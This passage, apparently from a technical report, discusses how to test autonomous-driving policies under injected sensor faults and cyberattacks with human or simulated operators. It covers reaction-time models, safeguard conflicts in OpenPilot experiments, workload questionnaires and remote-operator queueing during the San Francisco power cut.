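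The grid is too large to run in full with human operators. Running 30 episodes for each of its 20 combinations takes 600 episodes per policy and direction, or almost 17 hours of driving if an episode lasts 100 seconds. Testers can run the whole grid without an operator and then choose two or three settings for the human sessions. The most informative settings are probably those where the policy alone recovers only some of the time, because an operator can make a difference there.

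Testers can inject disturbances that are stronger than those used in training or different in kind. Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF on higher severities and on differently shaped areas of damage. In training, for instance, 8 to 25% of the LiDAR map was blocked, while the average in the harshest third of the tests was 64%. VG-SAF's estimate of sensor damage still responded strongly. With new shapes of damage, its planned-path error stayed near 0.3 metres in conditions where the version without reliability weighting reached 1.3 metres. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures how often the vehicle crashed.

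A stricter test would inject disturbances at an entry point where none were injected during training. If a policy was trained with false LiDAR readings, for example, the final test can include a steering offset or a delay. Wu and colleagues found that policies trained against an adversary tended to overfit to the attacks used in training, and a test that reuses those attacks would not reveal this. As with the scenes, the final disturbances should stay hidden from anyone still tuning the shield.

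## Putting the human into the test

A policy will be unable to handle some disturbances alone, and the result then depends on the operator. In a test, the operator can be a real person, a program that follows fixed rules, or a second trained policy that takes over when the first one errs. The meaning of a takeover rate depends on this choice and on details of the set-up, such as whether an alarm sounds.

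### People, rules and trained experts

Only real participants can show whether a person notices that something is wrong, but testing them is slow. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator for 90 minutes each. Each driver experienced eight silent failures (failures without an alarm), so 36 hours of participants' time produced 192 failures.

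The same person also responds differently from one takeover to the next. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) repeatedly exposed 20 drivers to steering failures. About 61% of the variation their model predicts comes from differences among the same driver's responses, and about 35% from differences between drivers. One takeover is therefore weak evidence of what that driver would do next time.

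A rule-based driver model brakes or steers a set time after a trigger, such as a collision warning. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and testers can set its reaction time, which they can't do with a person. But it never misses a trigger, whereas a person looking at a phone might. It also responds only to its triggers, like the simulated driver in the 2022 OpenPilot attacks.

A trained expert is a second policy that drives well and monitors the tested policy. It takes over when their commands differ too much, or when it would almost never have chosen the tested policy's command. It can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule and supply the many takeovers that a method like HACO needs in training. However, an expert that receives the same corrupted readings as the tested policy may make the same mistake, while one that receives clean readings represents an operator with a perfect view.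 The expert also responds within one control step, a tenth of a second in the RAIL set-up, unless testers add a delay.

| Stand-in | Cost | Repeatability | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | High | Low | Whether people notice the failure and how they drive afterwards | The effect of reaction time with all else equal |
| Rule-based driver | Low | High | How results change with reaction time and warnings | Whether a person would have noticed |
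| Trained expert | Low once trained | High | Whether a skilled driver could still have saved the car | Human delay, distraction or confusion |

Testers can also fit a driver model to human data. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses drivers' pedal and steering movements from the first seconds after a handover. Rule-based driver models are probably least realistic in those seconds, because they just steer back to the middle of the lane. But a touchscreen prompted the drivers to take over, so the data can't show whether they would have noticed a silent failure.

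### What the protocol has to state

The protocol should state what the operator sees. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to silent failures in recorded CARLA drives. All of them saw the true road, and three quarters also saw a display of the car's view of it. One version drew a box around each object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Drivers with this display rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without a display did. Another version drew the car's planned path, which raised drivers' trust even though the car was about to fail.

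None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who reported higher awareness took over more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. But a driver can spot a missing box only by seeing the real pedestrian. A remote operator whose only view is a corrupted camera feed can't make that comparison, so a test that shows the operator the true scene will probably overestimate how well a remote operator would do.

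Some attacks affect the operator directly. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes a simulator experiment with four attacks, one of which blinded both the car's sensor and the driver with a bright light on the windscreen. Some participants took over during the attacks, while others left the car in autonomous mode and had collisions.

Whether an alarm sounds affects both what the operator has to do and how testers measure reaction time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car requested a takeover when it was seven seconds from a collision, and participants had to drop a memory task and resume driving. A takeover request is a natural point from which to measure reaction time. When a failure triggers no alarm, testers have to measure from the step at which the disturbance began, which the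 simulator can log.

On real roads, there may be no record of when a failure began. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that many takeovers from driver-assistance systems happen without a request, so it times the driver's first action relative to the moment the system disengaged. This timing helps describe a takeover, but it doesn't measure how long the driver took to notice a problem.

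Participants' expectations also matter. George and colleagues told participants that the automation was still in development and could cause collisions, and every automated drive then included a failure. In *Under pressure*, a simulator study of ransomware and a screen failure, participants were told that the car could steer, control its speed and overtake, but that they were responsible if it failed. Mole and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that drivers facing an unpredictable takeover respond about a second later than drivers who have already experienced one.

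Two other experiments varied how drivers were prepared. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* describes an on-road study of 50 drivers in a heavy vehicle, designed to measure the effects of knowing about the threat, having a response protocol and being a professional driver. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* compared drivers given cyberattack training with drivers given placebo training. The first group looked more often at information relevant to the attack. Testers who brief their operators thoroughly should therefore expect better results than ordinary owners would achieve. They can limit this problem by including drives without a failure and by analysing each person's first failure separately.

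Experiments that use a steering wheel can still differ in how control passes to the operator. George and colleagues compared two designs. In traded control, the driver took full control by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and the automation began to take back control once the torque had stayed below that level for a second. In shared control, the driver and the automation applied torque to the wheel at the same time.

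Reaction times were about 1.3 standard deviations shorter with shared control than with traded control. Some of this difference may come from how they were defined, because the reaction ended at the first opposing torque in shared control and at the transfer of authority in traded control. Wang and colleagues instead counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel, and Mole and colleagues had drivers pull a paddle.

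These experiments also differ in whether the disturbance continues after a takeover. Mole and colleagues' steering bias stopped when the automation disengaged, so the driver took over a car without the fault. With shared control, the automation could keep steering towards a motorcyclist while the driver resisted it. Wang and colleagues paused the simulation at the takeover and skipped the rest of a successful event, so their success rate measures how often drivers acted in time, not whether they would have avoided the crash.

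### A rule-based driver under attack

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, used a rule-based driver to test OpenPilot. The 2022 attack study also tested OpenPilot, but this time the tests ran in MetaDrive. They assumed that an attacker sticks a specially designed patch on the car ahead or on the road to mislead OpenPilot's camera. They imitated the patches by changing the perception software's output by amounts taken from earlier research.

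In all six scenarios, OpenPilot drives at 50 miles per hour and approaches slower traffic from 60 or 230 metres behind:

- The car ahead stays at 30 miles per hour.
- It speeds up from 30 to 40.
- It slows down from 40 to 30.
- It travels at 30 and then brakes suddenly to a stop.
- It stays at 30 while another car cuts in.
- Two cars ahead travel at 30, and the nearer one changes lanes.

The tests used three types of fault. The first made the car ahead seem further away than it was, by 10 metres when it was within 80 metres, by 15 metres within 25, and by 38 metres within 20. The second changed the curvature of the car's intended path by 3% as the car crossed the patch. The third combined the two. Each configuration of safeguards had 360 runs of about 100 seconds, ten for each combination of fault type, starting distance and scenario.

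The simulated driver responded 2.5 seconds after a trigger. It braked hard without steering in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a gap of less than about a vehicle length, a speed more than 10% above the limit, or a car cutting in. It steered back to the middle of the lane in response to a lane departure warning or a predicted distance to the lane line of less than half a metre. The distance fell below half a metre in four of the six scenarios even without an attack, so the driver may sometimes have stepped in for reasons unrelated to the attack.

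Chen and colleagues added two other safeguards. A command check blocked acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking above 3.5. Automatic emergency braking began braking at 90% force when the time to collision (the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) fell below v/3.8 seconds, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 50 miles per hour, the threshold is 5.9 seconds, so braking begins about 53 metres behind a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The emergency braking used either the corrupted distance or data from an independent sensor.

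Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them in the sudden-stop scenario, so the attacks didn't cause every accident. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each configuration prevented an accident.

| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
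| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command check | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Driver, check and braking with corrupted data | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Driver, check and braking with independent data | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| Braking with corrupted data | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Braking with independent data | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Recovery network | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

With about 120 runs per fault type, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The margin is probably wider when the rate is applied to other roads and traffic, because the ten repetitions of a scenario are likely to be similar. The results for the driver alone under false distance also seem to contain a misprint, since the outcomes add up to only 92%. The 40% prevention rate would be correct if the forward collision rate were 59.17% instead of the printed 51.17%.

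The clearest result is that automatic braking prevented every accident from false distances when it had data from an independent sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the corrupted distance. It probably prevented them all partly because it was set to brake early, and a system that waits longer might prevent fewer.

The independent sensor may also have helped the simulated driver. In the false-distance runs with all three safeguards, the driver braked in 93% of runs when the braking system had independent data and in 43% when it had corrupted data. The likely reason is that the collision warning used the same data as the braking system. An operator who waits for a warning may therefore fail to brake when the sensor behind it is wrong.

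The recovery network is the study's closest equivalent to a trained expert. It learned to predict steering and acceleration from fault-free driving, and it took over when its commands had differed from OpenPilot's by a large enough margin for long enough. Although it received clean data during the attacks, it prevented fewer accidents than the simulated driver. In the false-distance attacks, it avoided nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs. A trained stand-in doesn't necessarily show the best an operator could do, so testers should check that it can drive the scenes alone before using it as the operator.

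Chen and colleagues then varied the reaction time with only the driver active. The table gives prevention rates in percent.

| Fault | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False distance | 53.3 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| False curvature | 77.5 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| Both | 70.8 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 60.8 | 53.3 |

Most differences between neighbouring columns are small enough to be noise, but the drop from 77.5% to 40.0% under false curvature is too large for that. A fast response matters most there because the car leaves its lane quickly. For false distance, the difference between the fastest and slowest drivers is about 12 points, which chance could explain.

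It seems odd that the driver prevented more accidents when both faults were present. The distance fault may have prompted the driver to brake. The driver braked in 64% of the combined runs but in only 30% of the runs with false curvature alone, and braking may have stopped the car before it left the lane. If so, the driver succeeded partly because the list of triggers happens to suit this combination of faults.

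### When the safeguards conflict

The driver alone prevented 69% of accidents from the combined fault, but adding the command check and automatic braking lowered the rate to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to automatic braking, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver. Most of the accidents were lane departures, which braking is poor at preventing.

This explanation is plausible, but their results also suggest that the command check did harm. The driver and the check, without automatic braking, prevented only 38% of accidents, and adding automatic braking raised that rate by 12 to 13 points. It's unclear why, but the check might have weakened the driver's emergency braking and so let a drifting car travel further. The study didn't test the driver and automatic braking without the check, which would show whether automatic braking itself interferes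 with the driver.

Testers who add an operator to a shielded policy should therefore run each safeguard alone and in every pair. The protocol should also state the order of priority, because giving the driver priority over automatic braking might have produced a different ranking from the same software.

The car could give control to whichever driver, human or automated, has the better view, instead of using a fixed order. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a manager that assigns control to either a simulated human or an automated driver. Fog, darkness or a blocked sensor could impair the perception of one or both. Training penalized the manager for collisions and for switching too often.

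Fuchs and colleagues report that the manager avoided collisions whenever at least one driver could, and that the team outperformed either driver alone. Compared with a manager that chose at random, their manager prevented up to 26 avoidable collisions. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, so the comparison with each driver alone is more informative.

A disturbance test could use the same design and run each scene with neither driver impaired, only the policy impaired, only the operator impaired, and both impaired. Takeovers should help most when only the policy is impaired, and may do harm when only the operator is. In a real car, the manager would also have to recognise that a sensor was corrupted, which an attacker would try to hide, and hand over control early enough for the operator to respond.

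### How quickly people respond

The 2.5-second reaction time in the OpenPilot study comes from transport guidelines and earlier research. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports a similar average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review also covers conditionally automated driving, in which the car normally requests the takeover, so its average may not apply to silent failures.

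Mole and colleagues measured responses to a silent failure much like a steering offset. A car travelled at 8 metres per second around a bend on a road 3 metres wide, and a constant bias then made it turn too much or too little. The researchers described each failure by its time budget F, the time until the car would leave the road if nobody acted. Their results imply an average response time R, in seconds, of about

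R = 0.64F − 0.33

For the four failures that drivers saw repeatedly, with time budgets of 2.2, 4.7, 7.1 and 9.6 seconds, the formula gives response times of about 1.1, 2.7, 4.2 and 5.8 seconds. Drivers took longer to respond when the car drifted slowly, but still had more time to spare. A fixed response time of 2.5 seconds is therefore too long for the most severe of these failures and too short for the mildest.

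The two response times are also measured from different moments. Mole and colleagues count from the onset of the failure, while the simulated driver's 2.5 seconds begin only when a trigger occurs. If the trigger is the half-metre distance to the lane line, the car has already been drifting for a while. For steering faults, the simulated driver therefore takes even longer than 2.5 seconds to respond when measured from the onset of the failure.

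However, the drivers in this experiment had unusually good conditions, with no traffic and a bias in every trial, though some biases were negligible. They left the road only nine times. When they also had to listen for target letters, they took over with about a tenth of a second less time remaining and steered about 12% less for the same degree of danger.

From these data, Mole and colleagues predicted that 1.3% of failures with a two-second budget would take the car off the road, or 4.4% with the listening task. They then added one second to represent surprise. For typical bends on a rural road and a motorway, where a car that stopped turning would have budgets of 1.6 and 2.7 seconds, the predicted share rose to more than 75%. This is an extrapolation, but it shows that a test with well-prepared volunteers could badly underestimate how often cars would leave the road.

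Wang and colleagues found that participants failed to take over in 14.5% of the recorded events, although they had practised with a silent failure. The simulated driver, by contrast, always responds once a trigger occurs. When participants did take over, they had on average 1.1 seconds left before the collision. That can't be compared directly with the 2.5 seconds, which is a reaction time. Participants acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something initially hid the hazard.

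A more realistic rule-based driver could draw a new response time for every run. Testers would first run the scene without an operator to find F and then use the formula above, with random variation of about 8% of F to reflect how one person's response time varies. They could add one second for surprise and have the driver miss about 15% of failures. These values come from different experiments, so they are only starting points, and testers who have data from their own participants should use those instead.

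### When nobody could respond in time

Before inviting participants, testers can calculate whether a steering fault gives them a chance. A car with wheelbase L, speed v and a steering error of δ radians turns away from its intended direction at about vδ/L radians per second. After t seconds, its heading is off by vδt/L, so it moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up this movement gives a sideways drift of

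y = (1/2)(v²/L)δt²

Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second and has a wheelbase of 2.8 metres. For it to drift 1 metre in 2.5 seconds, δ has to be

δ = 2 × 1 × 2.8 / (15² × 2.5²) ≈ 0.0040 radians

Full steering in the RAIL experiments is 0.35 radians, so this bias is about 1.1% of full steering. A larger bias, if uncorrected, moves the car a metre sideways in less than 2.5 seconds. In a lane with 0.85 metres to spare on each side, the car crosses the line before the simulated driver acts, even if the driver's reaction time is counted from the start of the fault.

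| Bias, share of full steering | Time to drift 1 m | Drift after 1 s | Drift after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.8 s | 0.07 m | 0.4 m |
| 1% | 2.7 s | 0.14 m | 0.9 m |
| 2% | 1.9 s | 0.28 m | 1.8 m |
| 5% | 1.2 s | 0.70 m | 4.4 m |
| 10% | 0.8 s | 1.41 m | 8.8 m |

Real drivers might cope with the 1.1% bias. It turns the car by about 1.2 degrees per second, almost exactly the rate in the second most severe of Mole and colleagues' repeated failures. For a budget of 2.5 seconds, their formula gives an average response time of 1.3 seconds, and by then the car would have drifted only about a quarter of a metre. A driver who didn't expect the failure might need another second, by which time the car would have drifted about 0.8 metres and would still be moving sideways.

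At 5%, the car drifts a metre in 1.2 seconds, while the drivers in that experiment took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to the most severe failure. Even a prepared driver would barely have begun to correct the steering by then. At 10%, the car crosses the line before a typical driver responds. In some tests, therefore, no human could prevent a crash, so a high crash rate is not evidence that the operator was inattentive.

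The formula assumes that the policy doesn't steer against the bias. A policy that steers against it gives the operator more time and sometimes makes a takeover unnecessary. The formula also ignores tyre slip, which matters for large errors. At 15 metres per second, a bias of 40% would require a sideways acceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide.

The grid of steering offsets suggested earlier starts at 5% of full steering, which is too strong for a human session at this speed unless the policy corrects most of it. Testers can add offsets of 1% and 2%, or halve the speed, which doubles the time the car takes to drift a given distance. They should report the time budget for each setting, measured with the policy driving and no operator, and exclude settings that no operator could recover from when scoring the operator.

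## Measuring the operator's workload

An operator who always takes over in time may still find the job too demanding to keep up for a whole shift. A takeover log records the operator's actions, such as how often they took over, how long they drove and how much they changed the policy's commands. Workload is the effort and attention the job takes and the stress and fatigue it causes. Much of it can build up while the operator is only watching and the log has no entries.

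### Equal takeovers, unequal work

Suppose two operators each supervise a ten-minute drive. Both take over three times, for four seconds each time, and make the same corrections. Operator A's car sounds an alarm before each failure, so A can relax between alarms. Operator B's car fails silently, so B has to check every movement of the car against the road for the full ten minutes. Their logs are identical, each with 12 seconds of manual driving. But if both also had to press a button whenever a small light came on, A might miss 5% of the lights and B 30%.

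A takeover count can fall as workload rises, because a tired operator notices fewer faults. Under false commands, RAIL needed takeovers in half as many episodes as HAIM-DRL. Its operator probably drove less, but this result doesn't show that supervising it took half the effort.

Testers therefore need to log the operator's actions and measure their workload separately. For the log, the number of takeovers and the total time in control are easy to record. The size of the correction takes a little more work, because the policy has to keep producing commands in the background while the operator drives. Testers can then average

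D = ‖aₕ − aₙ‖

over all the steps of a takeover, where aₕ is the operator's command, aₙ is the policy's, and D is the distance between them.

### What the takeover cost leaves out

HAIM-DRL uses the same takeover cost as HACO, one minus the cosine of the angle between the operator's command and the policy's. Li and colleagues say HACO reduces the operator's "cognitive cost", and Huang and colleagues say HAIM-DRL reduces "cognitive load". Neither team measured workload with a questionnaire or any other method, and both inferred the reduction from takeovers and the takeover cost.

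Directly opposed commands cost the maximum of 2, while commands in the same direction cost nothing, however much they differ in strength.

Suppose the policy is already turning and braking with (0.2, −0.4), where the first number is steering and the second is acceleration, but the operator thinks this is half as much as the situation needs and commands (0.4, −0.8). The cosine is

(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) / (0.447 × 0.894) = 0.40 / 0.40 = 1

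and the cost is zero. An operator who stamps on the brake because the car is braking too gently may be having the worst moment of the drive, and it costs the policy nothing.

| Policy's command | Operator's command | Takeover cost | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.8) | 2 | 1.60 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | 0.45 |
| (0.01, 0) | (−0.01, 0) | 2 | 0.02 |

The third row has the opposite problem. Both commands are almost zero and the operator has barely corrected anything, but the cost is again the maximum. If either command is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a special rule.

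Duration doesn't count either, because both methods penalize only the first step of a takeover. A one-second takeover and a 30-second one receive the same penalty if they begin the same way. The first step may also poorly reflect what the operator wants, since a foot takes longer than a tenth of a second to reach the brake.

These omissions are reasonable in a training signal, which only has to discourage the policy from provoking takeovers. They matter more when someone uses the cost to judge a disturbance test. Suppose a fault pulls the steering to the right after the policy has issued its command. The policy steers left to compensate, and the alarmed operator takes over and steers left as well. The cost is close to zero because the two steering commands agree, although the operator has to correct for the fault alone.

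### The human's share of training

The operator drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps in the original HACO experiment and about 7,759 with HAIM-DRL, a little over a quarter in each case. When Huang and colleagues ran both methods, the operator drove for 610 fewer steps with HAIM-DRL than with HACO. This difference could be due to chance, since each method had three runs and the step counts varied by about 450 between runs.

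The comparison changes when workload is measured in minutes. HACO's training session lasted about 50 minutes and HAIM-DRL's about 65. If the steps were evenly spaced, HACO's operator drove for about 14 minutes and watched for 36, while HAIM-DRL's drove for 17 and watched for 48. HAIM-DRL may therefore have taken more of the operator's time despite using fewer human steps. The longer session could have an unrelated cause, such as a slower computer, but it would still add 15 minutes to the operator's work.

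A single percentage for the whole session also doesn't show how the operator's workload changed over time. Huang and colleagues report that after 20,000 steps the operator was still driving about 20% of the time with HAIM-DRL and 30% with HACO. The total takeover cost was about 10 with HAIM-DRL and 20 with HACO. Each takeover adds at most 2 to this total, so if the totals are for a single drive, the operator was still taking over at least five times per drive with HAIM-DRL and ten with HACO.

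Participants rested for at least three hours after each session of nearly an hour, which suggests that Li and colleagues expected the work to be tiring. HACO learned better from frequent, short takeovers than from rare, long ones, but the more effective pattern could also be more tiring for the operator. A workload questionnaire after each session would have been an easy way to check this.

### Asking the operator afterwards

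The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a drive, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The simplest version, Raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings. The performance scale has to run from good to poor so that, on every scale, a high number means a heavy workload.

Testers should publish the ratings on all six scales as well as the average, because different workloads can produce the same average. A rushed operator might give ratings of 70, 20, 80, 40, 60 and 30, which average 50, as would six ratings of 50 from an operator who was moderately busy in every way. Testers should also state the range of the scales. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of robots operated from 10,000 kilometres away, describes an average of 10.7 as low, but on a 21-point version of the questionnaire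 it would be about the middle.

Some researchers doubt that the original scales suit a person who mostly watches. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) introduces a version for cars that drive themselves under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. It covers takeovers and periods of automated driving, which older driving questionnaires were not designed for. A tester could use the original scales alongside it to compare results with decades of other work.

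Timing the workload questionnaire is the main difficulty in a disturbance test. If a two-second fault occurs in the third minute of a ten-minute drive, an operator asked at the end may rate the workload during the fault, during the last few minutes, or a mixture of the two. It helps to stop the drive about 30 seconds after the disturbance and ask about the last minute only. Some drives without a disturbance should stop at the same point, or the operator will learn that every drive with a questionnaire contained one.

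The outcome also affects the rating. An operator who has just crashed will probably report more frustration than one who made the same effort and avoided a crash. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing ratings separately for drives with and without a crash.

### Measuring during the drive

The operator performs a secondary reaction task throughout the drive. Every three to five seconds, a light flashes or a small motor vibrates, and the operator presses a button attached to a finger. Slow or missed responses suggest that supervising the car leaves the operator little spare attention.

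Measuring workload from responses to repeated signals works well over minutes of supervision but poorly for a short disturbance. With a signal every four seconds on average, a two-second disturbance contains a signal in about half of the drives. If 24 people each experience one such disturbance, the test yields about 12 responses. The ten seconds after the disturbance begins contain two or three signals per person, but that period also includes the recovery.

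A missed signal may mean that the operator was overloaded, or that they sensibly ignored a flashing light while avoiding a crash. The task also adds to the workload it measures. In the steering-failure experiment described earlier, drivers who also had to listen for letters took over with slightly less time to spare. Testers should run some drives without the task and check that takeovers happen at about the same time with and without it.

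Eye trackers and heart monitors can measure workload without requiring the operator to do anything extra. Pupils widen with mental effort, and gaze direction shows what the operator was checking. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* combined eye movements with measures of vehicle control, which helps distinguish drivers who only looked at the right place from those who also acted on what they saw. But pupils also respond strongly to light, so a glare attack makes them shrink even if the operator is working harder. The right comparison is a clean run with the same lighting, including the same glare if the attack uses glare.

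Heart rate rises with stress, but also with surprise and physical effort. At 70 beats per minute, a two-second disturbance spans only two or three beats. Heart-rate variability, a common sign of sustained mental effort, usually needs recordings of several minutes. Heart measures are therefore better for comparing stress between a drive with repeated faults and a fault-free drive than for measuring the load of a single takeover. Each operator also needs a resting recording first, because normal heart rates differ widely.

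### Checking what the operator knows

How hard an operator is working doesn't reliably show how well they understand the situation, so testers use situation-awareness probes to measure understanding directly. The tester pauses the simulator, blanks the screen and asks questions such as whether there was a car on the left or what the automation was about to do. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) examined awareness alongside takeovers because a driver can respond without knowing what went wrong.

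Pausing in the middle of a two-second disturbance ruins the takeover as a test, because the pause gives the operator time to think and a hint that something matters. Testers should pause to ask the probe questions in separate drives, at unpredictable moments, including some when nothing is wrong. Even then, a question about the left lane may make the operator check that lane for the rest of the session.

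Corrupted signals make the answers harder to score. If a phantom car appears on a remote operator's screen and the operator reports a car ahead, the answer matches the display but not the road. Testers should score it against the display to see whether the operator was paying attention, and against the road to see whether the disturbance deceived them.

### Passengers under attack and drivers under observation

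A cyberattack can also cause stress when it requires no action from the person in the car. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi in a virtual copy of Coventry. Each took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes in varying order. One ride was normal. In another, the car changed its route without permission or explanation. In the third, the tablet that passengers used to manage the trip froze and displayed a ransom demand for resuming the journey.

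After each ride, the passengers rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

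Both attacks made every rating worse. The unexplained change of route accounted for most of the drop in trust and the rise in perceived risk, and the ransom demand was not significantly worse on either measure. The test statistics for trust and privacy differ between the paper's text and its table, so the averages are more reliable than those statistics. Most of the passengers were young, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

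Alam and colleagues did not measure workload, and their passengers were not in control of a car. A safety driver might find the same attacks more stressful because of being responsible for the outcome, or less stressful because of being able to act. Still, the results give testers a reason to ask about trust and perceived safety alongside NASA-TLX. An operator who no longer trusts the car may watch it more closely and take over more often, even after the fault is gone.

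*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test platform that could collect much of this evidence from drivers. The platform connects CARLA to a simulator cockpit and to real vehicles, and can attack the driving system with altered sensor data or camouflaged objects. Meanwhile, it records the driver's eye movements, electrical brain activity and every takeover. The brain recordings need cautious interpretation during an emergency, because moving the head or clenching the jaw also produces electrical signals.

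Liu and colleagues suggest comparing takeover frequencies to judge how well driving systems withstand attacks. Operators A and B would look the same in that comparison. The platform's other recordings might distinguish them, but the paper presents no results from drivers, so it doesn't show how well those recordings track workload.

### What remote operators report

Research on other kinds of robot shows how workload changes when an operator gives up continuous control. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed robot, steering it remotely in one condition and letting it do part of the work in another. Average Raw TLX was 61.7 with remote steering and 32.9 with partial automation, which also lowered scores on all six scales. The difference is large, but ten people are too few to say precisely how large it would be elsewhere.

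The gain was smaller in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), where people moved a group of robots. The average workload score was 9.66 on a 21-point scale when they guided the group through a helper robot, compared with 11.87 for direct remote control. According to the paper, time pressure may not fall when both conditions have the same time limit. The same applies to driving, since a shield that makes supervision easier doesn't give the operator longer to react when the shield fails.

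Both studies compare ways of controlling a robot, but a disturbance test has to compare a working system with a failing one. Automation could lower the operator's average workload but still make rare failures harder to handle, so drives with and without a disturbance need separate workload scores.

Measuring fatigue takes longer sessions than most experiments provide. In *From Canada to Japan*, mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session, which might be an early sign of fatigue, but this was one significant result among many tests and could also be chance. Real shifts are much longer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour day or night shifts for the staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks. They leave their workstations during breaks and can report fatigue without punishment. May Mobility, which answered the same senator, asks its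 remote staff before every shift whether they are well rested. These precautions are sensible, but a self-report at the start of a shift can't show how alert someone is at the end. Testers could run the same short set of faults in the first and last hours of a realistic shift.

### One operator, several cars

A remote operator may be responsible for many cars, most of which need no help at any given moment. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This ratio works only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

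Take one operator with 40 cars and suppose that each request needs 30 seconds. These numbers are invented, apart from the rough ratio. On a normal day each car asks once every 100 minutes on average, so the operator receives 24 requests an hour and is busy 20% of the time. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before the operator responds is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)) = 0.2 × 30 / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 4 seconds

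where s is the time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy.

If a disturbance affects every car and all 40 request help at the same time, the first gets an immediate answer, the second waits 30 seconds, and the last waits 19.5 minutes. The average wait is almost ten minutes, and the operator works for 20 minutes without a break.

The problem gets worse if the disturbance continues and each car needs help again after four minutes of driving. The operator takes 20 minutes to help all 40 cars, so each car drives for four minutes and then stands still for 16.

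| Situation | Requests answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Requests at random times | 24 an hour | 4 seconds |
| All cars ask once, together | 40 in 20 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| All cars ask again after four minutes of driving | 120 an hour | 15.5 minutes |

The operator can answer at most 120 requests an hour. When requests arrive faster than that, the number answered stops rising and the queue grows, so testers have to record the queue length and waiting times. These waits are also much longer than the network delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds that companies report for their remote links.

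Sharing a pool of operators helps when only part of the fleet is affected. If 300 of 3,000 cars asked for help at once and all 70 operators were free, the last car would wait two minutes. If all 3,000 asked at once, the last car would wait 21 minutes.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 produced a real queue of this kind. Traffic lights failed across nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. "A concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively.

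The company's account shows that requests arrived together and that some cars waited too long, but it doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of agents on duty. Nobody can therefore use it to check the calculation above or to tell how stressful the day was for the staff. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted by Fortune (2025), thought that the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". His view fits the queue explanation, although software that asked for fewer confirmations would also have shortened the queue.

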